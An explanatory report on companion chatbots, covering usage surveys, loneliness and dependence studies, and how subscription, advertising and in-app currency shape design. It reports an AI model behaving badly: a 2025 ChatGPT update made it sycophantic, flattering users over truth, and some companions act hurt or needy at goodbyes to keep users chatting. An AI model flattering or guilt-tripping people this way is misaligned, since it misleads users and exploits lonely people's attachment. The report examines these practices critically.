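# Engagement and emotional reliance in companion chatbots: the product decisions

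## What companion chatbots are and who decides how they behave

A companion chatbot is one that a company designs, or a person uses, for an ongoing, personal and emotionally expressive relationship. The user writes or speaks, and a large language model (software trained on vast amounts of text to produce plausible continuations) generates the replies. The chatbot usually keeps the same name, manner and stored facts about the user from one conversation to the next, so the exchange comes to resemble one with a friend, mentor or romantic partner. Replika, Nomi and Character.AI are well-known examples. OpenAI does not market ChatGPT as a companion, but many people use it as one.

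Programs that imitate a sympathetic listener go back to ELIZA, which ran on hand-written rules in the 1960s. Replika opened in 2017 and grew from 2 million users in early 2018 to over 30 million by August 2024, according to *Digital Companionship* (Manoli, Pauketat and colleagues, 2026). *Playing Games with My Heart* (Rauh, Blankvoort and colleagues, 2026) reports that Replika's largest monthly gain in its first three years was half a million downloads in April 2020, when much of the world was in pandemic isolation. ChatGPT followed in 2022 and had 100 million users within two months, many of whom would never have looked for a companion app. In 2025, New York and then California passed laws aimed at companion chatbots.

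### Companions by design and companions by use

Definitions of companion chatbots differ mainly on whether the maker's intention matters. Rauh and colleagues studied only apps that advertise themselves as companions. California's law, *CA SB243*, instead uses capability as the test. It covers an AI system that gives "adaptive, human-like responses" and is "capable of meeting a user's social needs". It exempts customer-service bots and stand-alone voice devices, but otherwise, as the law firm Bass, Berry & Sims points out, a chatbot's purpose does not determine whether the law covers it. New York's definition also refers to keeping a user's history and sending unsolicited prompts. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation* calls California's definition slightly broader because it omits both.

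The broader definition fits what people do. Manoli and colleagues surveyed 202 people who spent more than three hours a week with either ChatGPT or Replika, and interviewed 30 of them. As the marketing would suggest, 13 of the 15 ChatGPT interviewees used it mainly as a productivity tool, and 14 of the 15 Replika interviewees used it mainly for company. Yet about a third of the ChatGPT group also used it as a confidant or counsellor, and about half of the Replika group also used it for practical tasks, such as writing help or language practice. When the survey respondents ranked sixteen roles for their chatbot, both groups put "advisor" near the top. Manoli and colleagues conclude that companion and assistant are positions on a spectrum, and that one person may move between them. The overlap is hard to dismiss, though the fractions are rough because each group had only 15 interviewees, all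 of them intensive users.

A user can drift gradually from asking a chatbot for information to confiding in it. A 37-year-old man began by asking ChatGPT general medical questions after his son was diagnosed with a chronic condition, and ended up treating it as a confidant. The product did not have to change for this to happen. It was available at any hour, did not tire, and adapted its replies to him. Interviewees valued the same qualities in Replika.

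For *My Boyfriend is AI* (2025), Pataranutaporn, Albrecht and colleagues used language models to classify 1,506 top-ranked posts from a Reddit forum for people with AI partners. They found that 10.2% of posts described a relationship that grew unintentionally out of practical use, compared with 6.5% in which the user had deliberately sought a companion. The partner was ChatGPT or another OpenAI system in 36.7% of posts, Character.AI in 2.6% and Replika in 1.6%. These are not market shares, since Replika users have their own forum. The two figures on origins cover less than a fifth of posts, so they support the claim that these relationships are often unintended better than the paper's claim that AI companionship "rarely begins intentionally".

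### How many people use them

The market for dedicated companion apps is small and concentrated. Rauh and colleagues report 16 active apps in 2022, 86 in 2024 and 337 in July 2025. Gadget Review's *AI Companion Apps Hit $120M as Digital Relationships Go Mainstream* (2025), using data from the analytics firm Appfigures, puts consumer spending at $82 million for the first half of 2025, with the top tenth of apps taking 89% of revenue. If that split held over the half-year, the other three hundred or so apps averaged about $30,000 each in revenue for the period. The market was growing fast, so the mid-2025 figures probably understate its present size. They also exclude people who use general assistants for company.

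In *Americans and AI 2026*, Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues (2026) report a Pew Research Center survey of 5,119 US adults from February 2026. About half used chatbots, and about a quarter used them daily. While 44% used ChatGPT, about a tenth or fewer used Character.AI. Pew Research Center's *Search and work are the most common uses for chatbots* (2026) reports that 10% of adults used chatbots for emotional support or advice and 4% for companionship. Among adults under 30, the shares were 20% and 7% (Pew Research Center, *1 in 5 adults under 30 say they get emotional support*, 2026). More than twice as many adults therefore use chatbots for emotional support as say they use them for companionship, so a company that counts only the second group will miss a lot of emotional use.

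Published figures on teenagers' use of AI companions differ, probably mostly because Common Sense Media and Pew asked different questions. Common Sense Media's *Talk, Trust, and Trade-Offs* (2025) reported that 72% of Americans aged 13 to 17 had used AI companions at least once and that 52% did so at least a few times a month. Respondents were told that using ChatGPT or Claude as a companion counted. Pew asked about particular purposes. In *How Teens Use and View AI*, McClain, Anderson and colleagues (2026) reported Pew's survey of the same age group in September and October 2025, which found that 64% used chatbots for any purpose, 16% for casual conversation and 12% for emotional support or advice. Dedicated apps alone are unlikely to account for the 72%, since Pew found that 59% of teenagers used ChatGPT and 9% used Character.AI, according to Engadget's *Nearly one-third of teens use AI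 chatbots daily*.

A newer survey, Common Sense Media's *AI Use by Tweens and Teens* (2026), falls in between. The survey covered 1,204 children aged 9 to 17 in March 2026. Of those who used AI, 37% had discussed feelings or personal problems with it, or roughly a third of all the children. Among daily users, 42% said a month without AI would be somewhat or very hard, though that figure includes reliance on AI for homework as well as company.

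In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that the most serious cases, users showing signs of "potentially heightened levels of emotional attachment", made up 0.15% of weekly ChatGPT users, according to Platformer's *OpenAI maps out the chatbot mental health crisis*. ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users at the time, so that is about 1.2 million people.

### Engagement, reliance and loneliness

Engagement is how much people use a product, measured in messages, minutes, sessions or days. Retention is the share of users who come back after a given time, such as a day or a week. Someone who chats for five minutes every evening counts fully towards retention but adds little to engagement. Companies track both because their servers record them automatically, but neither measures whether the user is better off.

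Emotional reliance means depending on a chatbot for comfort or company so far that it displaces other people or is hard to stop. Long use alone does not establish it. *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* (2026), a study of teenagers, defines dependence by what became secondary to the chatbot, not simply by frequency of use. One respondent in *The Rise of AI Companions* (2025) described a growing dependence on chatbots for emotional support that got in the way of seeking help from friends, family or professionals. If a company has only usage data, how often people turn to a chatbot and how their behaviour changes over time may be better signs of possible dependence than session length, judging by young adults' answers in *Always Want to Use it for Everything* (2026). The same study found a mismatch between existing dependence questionnaires and participants' own accounts of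 being dependent, so there is no settled way to measure it.

Loneliness is the distress of having less or poorer human contact than one wants, which is different from being alone. A hermit may not be lonely, whereas one of Manoli and colleagues' interviewees, a woman of 50 in a long-term relationship, turned to Replika for the attentiveness she missed in her partner. For a product team, living alone is therefore a poor proxy for loneliness, and more hours of conversation don't necessarily make a user less lonely.

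Friction is anything that makes continued use slower or more deliberate, such as a break reminder or a time limit. A dark pattern is a design that steers users against their own interest for the company's benefit. Rauh and colleagues adopt a definition under which the designer's intention is irrelevant, so a team can ship a dark pattern in good faith by keeping whichever version of a screen made people stay longest.

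### The layers of control

*Emotional Engagement by Design* (Bittner, Skrzyppek and Ostern, 2025) sorts companion features by what the user encounters: the AI's identity, the structure of the interaction and the level of emotional engagement. These categories are useful for describing the product, but asking where in the system someone set a behaviour is a better way to find out who is responsible for it and how soon it could be changed. The division of labour below is typical, though job titles vary and one person in a small company may hold several of these roles.

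| Layer | What it settles | Who usually controls it | Time to change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | General temperament: warmth, agreeableness, readiness to claim feelings | Researchers at the company that builds the model | Weeks or months for new behaviour; about a day to restore an old version |
| Persona instructions | Name, character, tone, forbidden topics | Designers and model-behaviour staff; users who create characters | Hours |
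| Memory | Which facts about the user go back into later conversations | Product managers and engineers; users, where they can edit the store | Days for the rules; a deleted history may be gone for good |
| Interface | Avatar, voice, how a chat opens and closes | Designers | Days to weeks |
| Notifications | When and how often the chatbot writes first | Product managers | A day |
| Pricing | Subscriptions, advertising, in-app currency | Executives and product managers | A day for new customers |

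Training is a slow way to change how a chatbot behaves. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the steps. Engineers take a model already trained on general text, tune it on examples of good responses, and then have it write replies to prompts. Each reply gets a combined score, called a reward signal, based on whether it is correct, whether it is safe, and whether users like it. The engineers then adjust the model to make high-scoring replies more likely. OpenAI made five major updates of this kind to GPT-4o in roughly a year. According to Search Engine Journal's *OpenAI Flags Emotional Reliance On ChatGPT As A Safety Risk*, OpenAI later trained ChatGPT's default model to discourage exclusive attachment.

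Persona instructions are text that the company places ahead of every conversation, and it can change them overnight. Changing the model itself usually takes longer. In April 2025, OpenAI did both after an update made ChatGPT markedly sycophantic, meaning that it flattered and agreed with users at the expense of truth or their own good. OpenAI completed the release on a Friday. By Sunday the problem was plain, and staff rewrote the instructions late that night. *A comparison of ChatGPT/GPT-4o's previous and current system prompts* (Willison, 2025) reproduces both versions, the earlier of which told the model to "adapt to the user's tone and preference". The new instructions removed much of the harm but evidently not enough, and on Monday OpenAI began restoring the previous model, which took around 24 hours. The full reversal was quick only because the older model was already finished. A team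 that wants a temperament its model has never had must wait for training, and a company that rents its model from another firm has to persuade the supplier or switch to a different one.

The outer layers of a chatbot product, such as its voice and notifications, can change a user's relationship with it even when the wording of its replies stays the same. In 2024 OpenAI gave ChatGPT a voice that sighed and paused for breath. The New York Times reported that some outside testers told it "I'll miss you" when their work ended. Replika shows its character in a furnished room and keeps a "diary" for it, which suggests that the character's life continues while the app is closed. Notifications add to this impression by delivering proactive messages, which the chatbot sends when the user has not written first. Companies also decide which of these features to charge for.

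Users control more of the persona layer than people usually assume. HiWaifu, Linky and Paradot all offer characters made by other users. Members of the Reddit forum save a description of their companion's style and paste it back into ChatGPT's settings whenever the style changes. But users don't control training, and an update can quickly undo their work.

Whoever decides whether to release a model when testers' opinions and user data conflict has more say over a companion's behaviour than whoever drafts its instructions. OpenAI faced such a conflict in April 2025. It had a Head of Model Behavior, Joanne Jang, whom VentureBeat quoted after the new model was rolled back. Before launch, some expert testers thought the model felt slightly off, but the company also had favourable results from an A/B test, which gives random groups of users different versions and compares what they do. OpenAI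 released the model on the strength of the test, and later called that the wrong decision.

### An invented app and the order of its decisions

Later examples use an invented app with round numbers. It has 100,000 weekly users, of whom 5,000 pay $10 a month. Revenue is $50,000 a month, or 50 cents per weekly user. The other 95,000 users pay nothing, although every reply to them uses computing time. If 250 subscribers left, revenue would fall by 5%, but the weekly user count would fall by only 0.25%, which nobody would notice on a chart. If OpenAI's rate of heightened attachment applied here, about 150 users would show signs of it in a given week. The actual number would presumably be higher, since people install a companion app to become attached to something.

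The team behind such an app makes its decisions in a fairly natural order. It first needs a view of how companion chatbots affect loneliness and dependence, and who benefits from them. Then it chooses a measure of success and a training signal, sets how much emotion the chatbot shows, and decides whether and how to use names, personal histories and signs of a user's mood. Next it decides how to handle goodbyes, notifications and paid rewards, and then breaks, time limits and age restrictions. It tests for emotional reliance both before and after launch. Eventually the team will have to change or withdraw the chatbot, and by then some people will rely on it.

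## What companion chatbots do to loneliness and dependence

Talking to a companion chatbot makes many people feel less lonely for a while. Trials lasting two to four weeks have shown little evidence that the relief lasts, and in year-long surveys, people who use chatbots more tend to end up slightly worse off. These results conflict less than they seem to, because researchers measured loneliness at different times and compared the chatbot with different alternatives.

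Most of the effects are small. Researchers often express them as Cohen's d, the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread of scores. By convention, 0.2 is small and 0.8 is large. Other studies give regression coefficients, written β, which estimate how much an outcome changes with a predictor when other measured factors are held fixed.

### One session, and a week of sessions

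*AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (De Freitas, Uguralp and colleagues, 2024) provides the best evidence that companion chatbots relieve loneliness. The researchers built their own companion on OpenAI's models and asked people recruited online to spend 15 minutes talking to it, talking to a human stranger, watching YouTube or doing nothing. Participants rated their loneliness on a 100-point scale immediately before and after. Loneliness fell from 33.5 to 26.8 with the chatbot (d = 0.25) and from 38.4 to 31.3 with the stranger (d = 0.24). YouTube made no reliable difference, and people who did nothing became lonelier. These groups had only 37 to 58 members each because the researchers excluded about half of their 601 recruits, mostly because of a confusing comprehension question. The results held when the excluded people were included.

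Researchers ran a larger experiment, with 1,381 people, to find out why the chatbot helped. They used the same underlying model throughout but gave it different instructions. A caring, friendly companion reduced loneliness from 36.3 to 27.5 (d = 0.30). A businesslike assistant reduced it by about two points, and a bot that would only do arithmetic, unit conversion and grammar had no effect. Participants also rated how far they felt heard, meaning that the chatbot seemed to understand them and respond with attention and empathy. The companion scored 71 out of 100 and the assistant 25. Feeling heard explained more than twice as much of the companion's advantage over the assistant as its conversational competence did. This comparison is weaker evidence than the main result because participants rated the chatbot and their own loneliness at the same sitting, so anyone who had cheered up for another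 reason might have rated the chatbot generously.

Asking people about loneliness before they use a chatbot may also prompt them to report an improvement afterwards. De Freitas and colleagues therefore ran a version of the experiment in which they asked 713 people about loneliness only after the chat. Loneliness averaged 25.6 among those who had talked to the companion and 36.9 among those who had talked to the limited bot (d = 0.40). Any irritation with the limited bot, which refused nearly every request, probably explains little of the gap, because that bot had not raised average loneliness in the previous experiment.

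In the week-long trial, 314 people completed a 15-minute chatbot session every day, while 362 others only answered the loneliness questions. Loneliness fell during the session on all seven days, from an average of 36.6 to 30.7 (d = 0.20). But people typically began the next session about as lonely as they had begun the last, so most of the relief had worn off within a day. Loneliness also fell gradually over the week, but at about the same rate in the group without a chatbot. De Freitas (2026) describes the relief as acute and not cumulative in a later review of the field, *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets*.

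Harvard Business School paid for part of this work. The researchers say it was partly inspired by an interview with Replika's chief executive and investors, who all believed the app reduced loneliness. The researchers preregistered their experiments and published the data, which makes it harder to suspect that they sought a flattering result.

### Two to four weeks

Longer trials provide much less evidence that companion chatbots relieve loneliness. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (Guingrich and Graziano, 2025) randomly assigned 183 adults to either chat with Replika or play New York Times word games for at least ten minutes a day for 21 days. The 155 participants who finished the study completed a 20-question loneliness scale and an 18-question social health scale at the start and then weekly. The two groups did not differ significantly on either scale.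 Princeton University and the US National Science Foundation funded the research.

This result does not rule out a modest effect. With just under 80 people in each group, a standard calculation suggests that the trial could reliably detect only differences of about d = 0.45 or more, which is larger than most of the loneliness effects that De Freitas and colleagues measured. The Replika group did report more desire for company and support after one week (1.95 against 1.46 on a five-point scale) and after two, but the gap had closed by day 21. The questions asked whether people wanted or needed someone to talk to "right now", so a high score could reflect either a healthy desire for company or a lack of company.

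Four weeks after the trial ended, Guingrich and Graziano asked participants whether they had carried on. Of the 65 people who replied in each group, 22% had kept using Replika and 62% had kept playing the games. Only six were still using Replika by then, compared with 26 still playing. So a companion chatbot does not seem unusually habit-forming for an ordinary adult. But the researchers had paid these people to use Replika, whereas a company's customers seek it out. Six out of 65 is also about 9%, and a minority of that size can be enough to sustain a product.

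*A random human peer is better than a highly supportive chatbot* (Li, 2025) reports a two-week trial with 296 first-semester university students. Each day, they texted a randomly chosen fellow student, chatted with a supportive bot called Sam, or wrote in a journal. Only the students who texted each other became less lonely. According to UBC's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026), the chatbot did no better than the journal entry, which was a single sentence. Li told 404 Media, however, that people "do feel better" right after chatting with a bot.

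De Freitas fairly objects that the paired students had met briefly in person beforehand, and that Sam may not have remembered earlier conversations. A fellow first-year can also become a friend and introduce the student to other people. These differences make the trial a poor test of whose conversation is better, but it is still a good test of what a lonely student should do with ten spare minutes, at least on a campus full of other new arrivals. A housebound 80-year-old doesn't have a similar group of people to meet.

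Chatbots look better when the comparison group gets nothing. De Freitas cites a six-week trial in which college students who had a wellness-oriented companion became less lonely and felt more connected to their university than students without the app did. Some of the benefit could have come from having a new daily activity, which the other group lacked.

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest trial, run by OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab. The trial enrolled 2,539 people, of whom 981 completed 28 days of talking to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day. Four of the eleven authors worked for OpenAI. The team randomly varied the mode (text, a neutral voice or an expressive voice) and the topic (personal, impersonal or free choice). Each week they measured loneliness, time with other people, emotional dependence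 on the chatbot and "problematic use", meaning compulsive use with bad consequences.

Over the four weeks, participants became very slightly less lonely and socialised very slightly less (β = −0.02 for each). Everyone in the trial used a chatbot, so the holidays or the time of year could explain both changes. The randomised comparisons are more informative, though their effects were also small. For a given amount of use, people who talked by voice ended up a little less lonely and less dependent than people who typed, but this advantage faded among those who talked longest. People assigned personal topics ended up slightly lonelier but less dependent than those who could choose any topic. Among heavy users, impersonal conversation, such as asking for advice or explanations, was associated with greater dependence. A team that watches only for emotional conversations could therefore miss some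 users who are becoming dependent on its product.

### Why heavy use and loneliness go together

This trial's most quoted finding is that participants who spent longer with ChatGPT each day finished lonelier (β = 0.03), socialised less (β = −0.05) and scored higher on problematic use (β = 0.04) and emotional dependence (β = 0.10). The last figure means that someone whose daily use was one standard deviation above average, roughly the top sixth of users, ended about a tenth of a point higher on a five-point scale. Fang and colleagues set a minimum of five minutes a day and let participants choose how much longer to spend, so these results are only correlations, even though the trial was randomised.

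Such a correlation has at least three possible explanations. Long conversations with a chatbot might replace time with friends and make people lonelier. Lonely people might talk to chatbots for longer because they have fewer people to talk to. Or something else, such as a bereavement or a move to a new city, might cause both.

A correlation between heavy use and loneliness can be very misleading. Suppose that 20,000 of the invented app's 100,000 weekly users score 70 out of 100 for loneliness and chat for an hour a day, while the other 80,000 score 30 and chat for ten minutes. Chatting helps everyone, lowering the lonelier group's score by six points and the other group's by one. The heavy users end up at 64 and the light users at 29. An analyst looking only at the final scores would find that heavy users were much lonelier, even though the app had helped them most.

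Fang and colleagues reduced this problem by adjusting for how lonely each person was at the start, but this adjustment cannot account for later events. Someone who goes through a breakup in the second week may well talk to the chatbot more and also be lonelier by the fourth.

Self-selection can greatly distort comparisons between groups of chatbot users. In the companion paper on ordinary ChatGPT use, *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT*, Phang, Lampe and colleagues (2025) ran automated classifiers over about 400,000 real conversations. Most of the emotional signs they looked for appeared three to ten times as often in voice conversations as in text. But in the trial, which randomly assigned people to text or voice, the text conversations were more emotional. The two analyses counted slightly differently, but such a large reversal suggests that much of the gap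 in ordinary use came from who chose voice and why. The link between heavy use and loneliness may be due just as much to who the heavy users are.

Phang and colleagues, led by an OpenAI researcher, also surveyed 4,076 users. They compared a random sample of people who used ChatGPT's voice mode with "power users", who had been among its 1,000 busiest users on at least one day. The two groups gave broadly similar answers. Power users were only slightly more likely to call ChatGPT a friend, and only a minority of either group did so. But power users' conversations contained more emotional signs, and a small number of people accounted for a disproportionate share of the most emotional use, so averages over all users will hide them. The survey may also have missed some of them, because it was a voluntary pop-up on the website and voice mode was at first available only on phones.

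### A year

Two studies published in 2026 surveyed people repeatedly over about twelve months. Neither assigned anyone to use a chatbot, but this design can at least show which change came first.

For *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?* (2026), Folk and Dunn surveyed more than 2,000 adults in four Western countries. They surveyed them four times, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Chatbots Are Like Potato Chips*, and the influence appeared to run both ways. People who felt more emotionally isolated went on to use chatbots more for company, and people who increased that use felt more isolated four months later. The second finding relies on a single survey question. When Folk and Dunn used a broader measure of social connection, feeling disconnected still predicted more chatbot use, but chatbot use did not predict a significant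 loss of connection. They call the analysis exploratory and urge caution. Folk also resisted the word "spiral" when speaking to 404 Media, because other changes in people's lives could be driving both the isolation and the chatbot use.

In the other study, *Living with AI Companions*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,182 existing users of the companion product Character.AI and reached 439 of them again a year later. About a quarter of those 439 had stopped using it, and the researchers counted their later use as zero. Across all 439, people who had used it more intensively at the start tended to use it more for companionship a year later (β = 0.32), regardless of why they had first started using it. Those who kept up heavy use had lower well-being on a six-question scale that included loneliness. They also spent less time with other people in person (β = −0.17), which accounted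 for most of the link between heavy use and lower well-being.

Zhang and colleagues interpret this as displacement, with the chatbot taking time that would otherwise go to friends and family. That is plausible, but their data can't establish it because they asked about in-person contact only in the second survey, together with current use and well-being. A person who has become depressed may see fewer friends and turn to the chatbot as a result. Heavy use at the start of the year did not directly predict lower well-being at the end, and the link weakened when the researchers used estimates of use from earlier in the year. Dropout may also have biased the results. People who did not return tended to be heavier users and, separately, to have been happier at the start. If happy heavy users were the ones who left, the remaining sample would make heavy use look worse than it is. The researchers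 applied a statistical correction, but it can only partly address the problem when 63% of the sample has dropped out.

De Freitas objects that the year-long evidence on displacement lacks a non-AI comparison. An extra hour of television a day might be associated with an equally large drop in time with friends. The missing comparison matters less to a designer than to a psychologist, because even if a product is no worse than television, a lonely person may still not be someone who should use it for hours.

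### Who does better and who does worse

If chatbots help some people and harm others, the average effect would probably be near zero. Researchers have tried to tell the two groups apart, with limited success so far.

Companion users with few other people to turn to seem to fare worse. Stanford HAI's *AI Companions May Worsen Loneliness for Vulnerable Users, Stanford Study Finds* (2026) reports lower well-being among people with small social networks who sought emotional support from companions. In the OpenAI and MIT trial, people with a stronger tendency to become attached to others ended up lonelier (β = 0.11), and those who had used companion apps before ended up more dependent (β = 0.12). These are correlations too. Guingrich and Graziano tested a similar idea by comparing the 31 members of their Replika group who scored worst on loneliness, self-esteem and mental health with the other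 47. The 31 did not report a bigger effect on their social lives, but a sample this small could reveal only a large difference.

People's beliefs about how a chatbot has affected them are a poor guide to its actual effects. In the same trial, participants who saw Replika as more humanlike were much more likely to say that it had improved their relationships with friends and family, but their scores on the social health scale did not show a matching improvement. A team that relies on testimonials, or on a survey asking whether the app has helped, may well conclude from such users' answers that the product works.

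Benefit and dependence can also occur in the same person. *Irresponsible Counselors* (2026) summarises work by Liu and colleagues, who sorted companion users into types. One type, the "satisfied dependents", were less lonely than others and also had more problematic use. Similarly, *Study finds AI companions boost mental health while damaging offline connections* (Petrova, 2026) describes research in which companions appeared to improve users' own mental health while possibly harming their offline relationships. A single score for "user well-being" would average these benefits and harms.

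Fang and colleagues describe four patterns, which they call socially vulnerable, technology-dependent, dispassionate and casual. Treating these as customer segments would be a mistake, because each pattern groups traits and behaviours that were separately associated with the same outcome, and the researchers warn that the traits may not occur together in any one person. Severely lonely people are the most important group and the least studied. Dunn told the Association for Psychological Science that nobody yet knows whether chatbots help them, and called the question urgent.

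### Attachment and dependence

One possible explanation for why some users find it hard to leave is attachment theory, which psychologists first developed to explain the bond between infants and their carers. The theory holds that people under stress seek out particular figures who make them feel safe. De Freitas argues that companion chatbots can become such figures, and looks for the four usual marks of attachment. Users keep the chatbot close, with some leaving the app open while they work. They grieve when it is lost or altered. They go to it for comfort, and the short trials support this. The fourth mark is that a good attachment figure serves as a "secure base", giving a person the confidence to go out and do other things. De Freitas concedes that the evidence for this mark is the most tentative.

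In one survey that De Freitas cites, Replika users felt closer to their companion than to anyone except a close family member, whereas ChatGPT users ranked ChatGPT below every human relationship. He calls companions "hyper attachment objects" because they reply, seem to understand, rarely judge and are always there, a combination that people, pets and celebrities offer only in part.

De Freitas's more original suggestion is that companions also appeal to the urge to look after others. Several chatbots act hurt or needy when a user says goodbye, so a user who leaves is abandoning someone who seems to need them, as well as giving up a comfort. De Freitas predicts that guilt and a sense of responsibility towards the chatbot will explain withdrawal from human company better than comfort-seeking does. Nobody has yet tested this. If he is right, a product team could reduce this withdrawal by making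 the chatbot less needy, without making it less warm.

Attachment differs from emotional reliance, and most people benefit from being attached to someone. In a five-week trial by Chandra and colleagues, which Guingrich and Graziano describe, the 89 participants encouraged to talk to a chatbot about personal matters became more attached to it but not more dependent on it, and they grew to like other people's company more. The sign for designers to look for is whether the chatbot acts as a secure base, meaning a source of support that gives users the confidence to engage with the world, because this concerns what users do when the app is closed.

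### What a team may infer about a session, a month and a year

Much of the apparent disagreement disappears once the timing and the comparison stand side by side.

| Study | Length | Compared with | When people rated themselves | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| De Freitas and colleagues | 15 minutes | A stranger, YouTube or nothing | Just before and after | Less lonely, as with a stranger |
| De Freitas and colleagues | 7 days | Answering questions only | Before and after each session | Less lonely after each session, with no build-up |
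| Li | 2 weeks | A fellow student or a journal | Over the two weeks | No better than the journal; the student did better |
| Guingrich and Graziano | 3 weeks | Word games | Weekly | No significant difference |
| Fang and colleagues | 4 weeks | Other versions of ChatGPT | Weekly | Slightly less lonely on average; longer use went with more loneliness |
| Folk and Dunn | 12 months | No assigned alternative | Four times | More use came before more emotional isolation, on one of two measures |
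| Zhang and colleagues | About 12 months | No assigned alternative | Twice | Sustained use went with lower well-being |

A team can be fairly confident that one session with a warm, attentive chatbot will make the average user feel somewhat less lonely, about as much as a chat with a stranger would, and that most of the effect will be gone by the next day. Higher mood scores at the end of a conversation are therefore weak evidence that a product has a lasting effect on loneliness.

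A team may infer that, over about a month, five or ten minutes of use a day is unlikely to change an ordinary adult's loneliness much in either direction, and that most people who did not seek out a companion will drop it. These results are weak evidence about heavy users. The heaviest user in the OpenAI and MIT trial averaged under 28 minutes a day, barely more than the three hours a week that Manoli and colleagues required for entry to their survey of ChatGPT and Replika users. No trial described here has assigned people to the hours of daily use that cause the most concern. A company could run a fairer test on its own product by randomly assigning a lower limit to some willing heavy users, then comparing their loneliness and social contact with those of the other volunteers some months later.

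A team has reason to worry about the effects of a year's use, but it has no proof of harm and no basis for advertising a lasting benefit. The average effect, if it is real, is tiny. Zhang and colleagues found that using a chatbot one standard deviation more intensively was associated with well-being about 0.02 standard deviations lower, through reduced contact with people. An average that small could mean that all 100,000 users of the invented app are imperceptibly worse off, or that 98,000 are unaffected and 2,000 have dropped by a full standard deviation.

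## Who benefits, and when serving lonely people becomes exploiting them

A companion chatbot can make money without making anyone less lonely, because customers pay for access and features rather than results. Pricing still matters to customers, because it determines whether longer use adds to the company's income or to its costs, and therefore which versions of the product a team will want to keep.

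### What each revenue model rewards

A subscription brings in the same amount however much the customer writes. If each message in the invented app costs $0.001 in computing, a subscriber who sends 2,000 messages a month costs the company $2 and pays $10. One who sends 15,000, or about 500 a day, costs $15 and still pays $10. Above 10,000 messages a month, the company would be better off if the subscriber wrote less.

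Now suppose the app is free and advertising brings in $0.002 per message. The person who sends 15,000 messages a month brings in $30 and costs the company $15. The company now makes $15 a month on someone it lost $5 a month on under a subscription, and each extra message adds a tenth of a cent in profit.

The effect is the same across the whole app. If the 5,000 subscribers average 2,000 messages a month and the 95,000 free users average 300, computing costs $38,500 and leaves $11,500 of the $50,000 revenue for everything else. A redesign that makes free users write 20% more would cost another $5,700, about half of what was left. If free users saw advertisements, the same redesign would add $5,700 to profit, and the team would probably make the opposite decision after seeing the same change in behaviour.

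Subscriptions can still be harmful, because they reward a company for preventing cancellations. At $10 a month, cutting the monthly cancellation rate from 10% to 5% extends the average subscription from ten months to twenty and raises what the subscriber pays from $100 to $200. A company can achieve that by being useful or by making it painful to leave. The most profitable subscriber rarely writes but can't bear to leave. The cost of computing is also a weak safeguard against encouraging heavy use, because it keeps falling. At a tenth of the assumed price, the subscriber who sends 15,000 messages costs the company $1.50, which gives it little reason to want fewer messages.

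Many companies offer both a free and a paid version, which gives them a reason to keep the free one annoying. According to a complaint by the Pennsylvania Department of State, Character.AI's $9.99 monthly plan offers priority access, shorter "slow mode" delays and no waiting rooms. These features mostly let subscribers avoid delays that free users face. A company that sells such a plan gains if free users badly want to continue when the product slows down.

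With in-app currency, users pay for single actions. RoboRhythms, a blog and not a strong source, describes free users of Character.AI spending "charms" to regenerate a reply. If a new reply costs a tenth of a cent to generate and sells for ten cents, nearly all of the price is profit. The company then earns more when the first reply is slightly disappointing. It also earns most from people who buy repeatedly, who may well be the most attached users of a companion app.

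The value of chat data is less certain. Conversations can help a company train a better model, which may attract more users, who produce more conversations. According to Futurism, Character.AI and its investors once promoted the company as a "closed-loop" AI maker, though it later moved to models built by others. Kentucky's attorney general has alleged that the company retroactively repurposed user data to tune its model, according to the law firm FKKS. Where data is valuable, an account of a failing marriage is probably worth more than a hundred greetings, so a company has reason to encourage users to share personal details as well as to chat more.

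| Source of income | What brings in more money | Effect of an extra message | Main temptation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subscription | More sign-ups and fewer cancellations | A small cost | Make leaving painful |
| Advertising | More messages or minutes | A gain, if the advertisement pays more than the computing | Prolong conversations |
| In-app currency | More purchases | A gain only if it leads to a purchase | Charge at moments of strong feeling |
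| Chat data | More conversations, and more revealing ones | A possible later gain | Encourage disclosure |

### Character.AI's bankruptcy

Character.AI is a useful test of this reasoning because its bankruptcy made some of its finances public. On 12 October 2026, the company filed for Chapter 11 protection, which lets a US business keep operating while a court supervises its debts. *Character.AI files for bankruptcy, agrees to sell some assets for $20 million*, a Reuters report on KSL, gives estimated assets and liabilities of between $50 million and $100 million each. In a court application quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026), the company blamed high costs, "coupled with potential litigation related liabilities and regulatory engagement". But *Character.ai's Bankruptcy Documents Show the Economics of AI Don't Work* (Koebler, 2026) reports that the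 company's filings describe a business that was unsustainable even without the legal trouble.

Character.ai spent more on computing alone than it earned. Its computing bill was $56.1 million from January to August, or about $7 million a month, while monthly revenue was a little over $5.3 million, according to PYMNTS's *Character.ai Bankruptcy Exposes the High Cost of AI Companionship* (2026). With its other expenses, the company was losing $8 million to $9 million a month when it filed for bankruptcy.

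Character.AI's advertising revenue grew quickly but did not cover its computing costs. Rijo (2026) reports in *Character.ai loses $8m a month despite $2.5m in monthly ad sales* that monthly advertising revenue rose from $0.5 million to $2.5 million in thirteen months. The higher figure is about 36 cents for every dollar spent on computing. The comparison is rough, because some of the computing served people who saw no advertisements, but it suggests that extra messages were probably not profitable on average. The invented app's $0.002 per message is therefore optimistic. The owner of an advertising-funded companion profits from longer use only once computing is cheap enough or advertisers pay enough. Until then, the owner has more reason to show extra advertisements and use cheaper models. Koebler says Character.AI did degrade its product to save money, and that this did not work.

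Subscriptions brought in even less, if the available count is right. *Character.AI破产启示录* (杨, 2026), a Chinese-language analysis, reports about 139,000 subscribers among more than 20 million monthly users, and says these users spent an average of 75 minutes a day on the platform. At $9.99 each, the subscribers would pay about $1.4 million a month. That leaves well over $1 million of monthly revenue unexplained, so the count may be out of date or the company may have had other income. To close a gap of $8 million a month through subscriptions, the company would have needed about 800,000 more subscribers, before counting app-store commissions and the cost of serving them.

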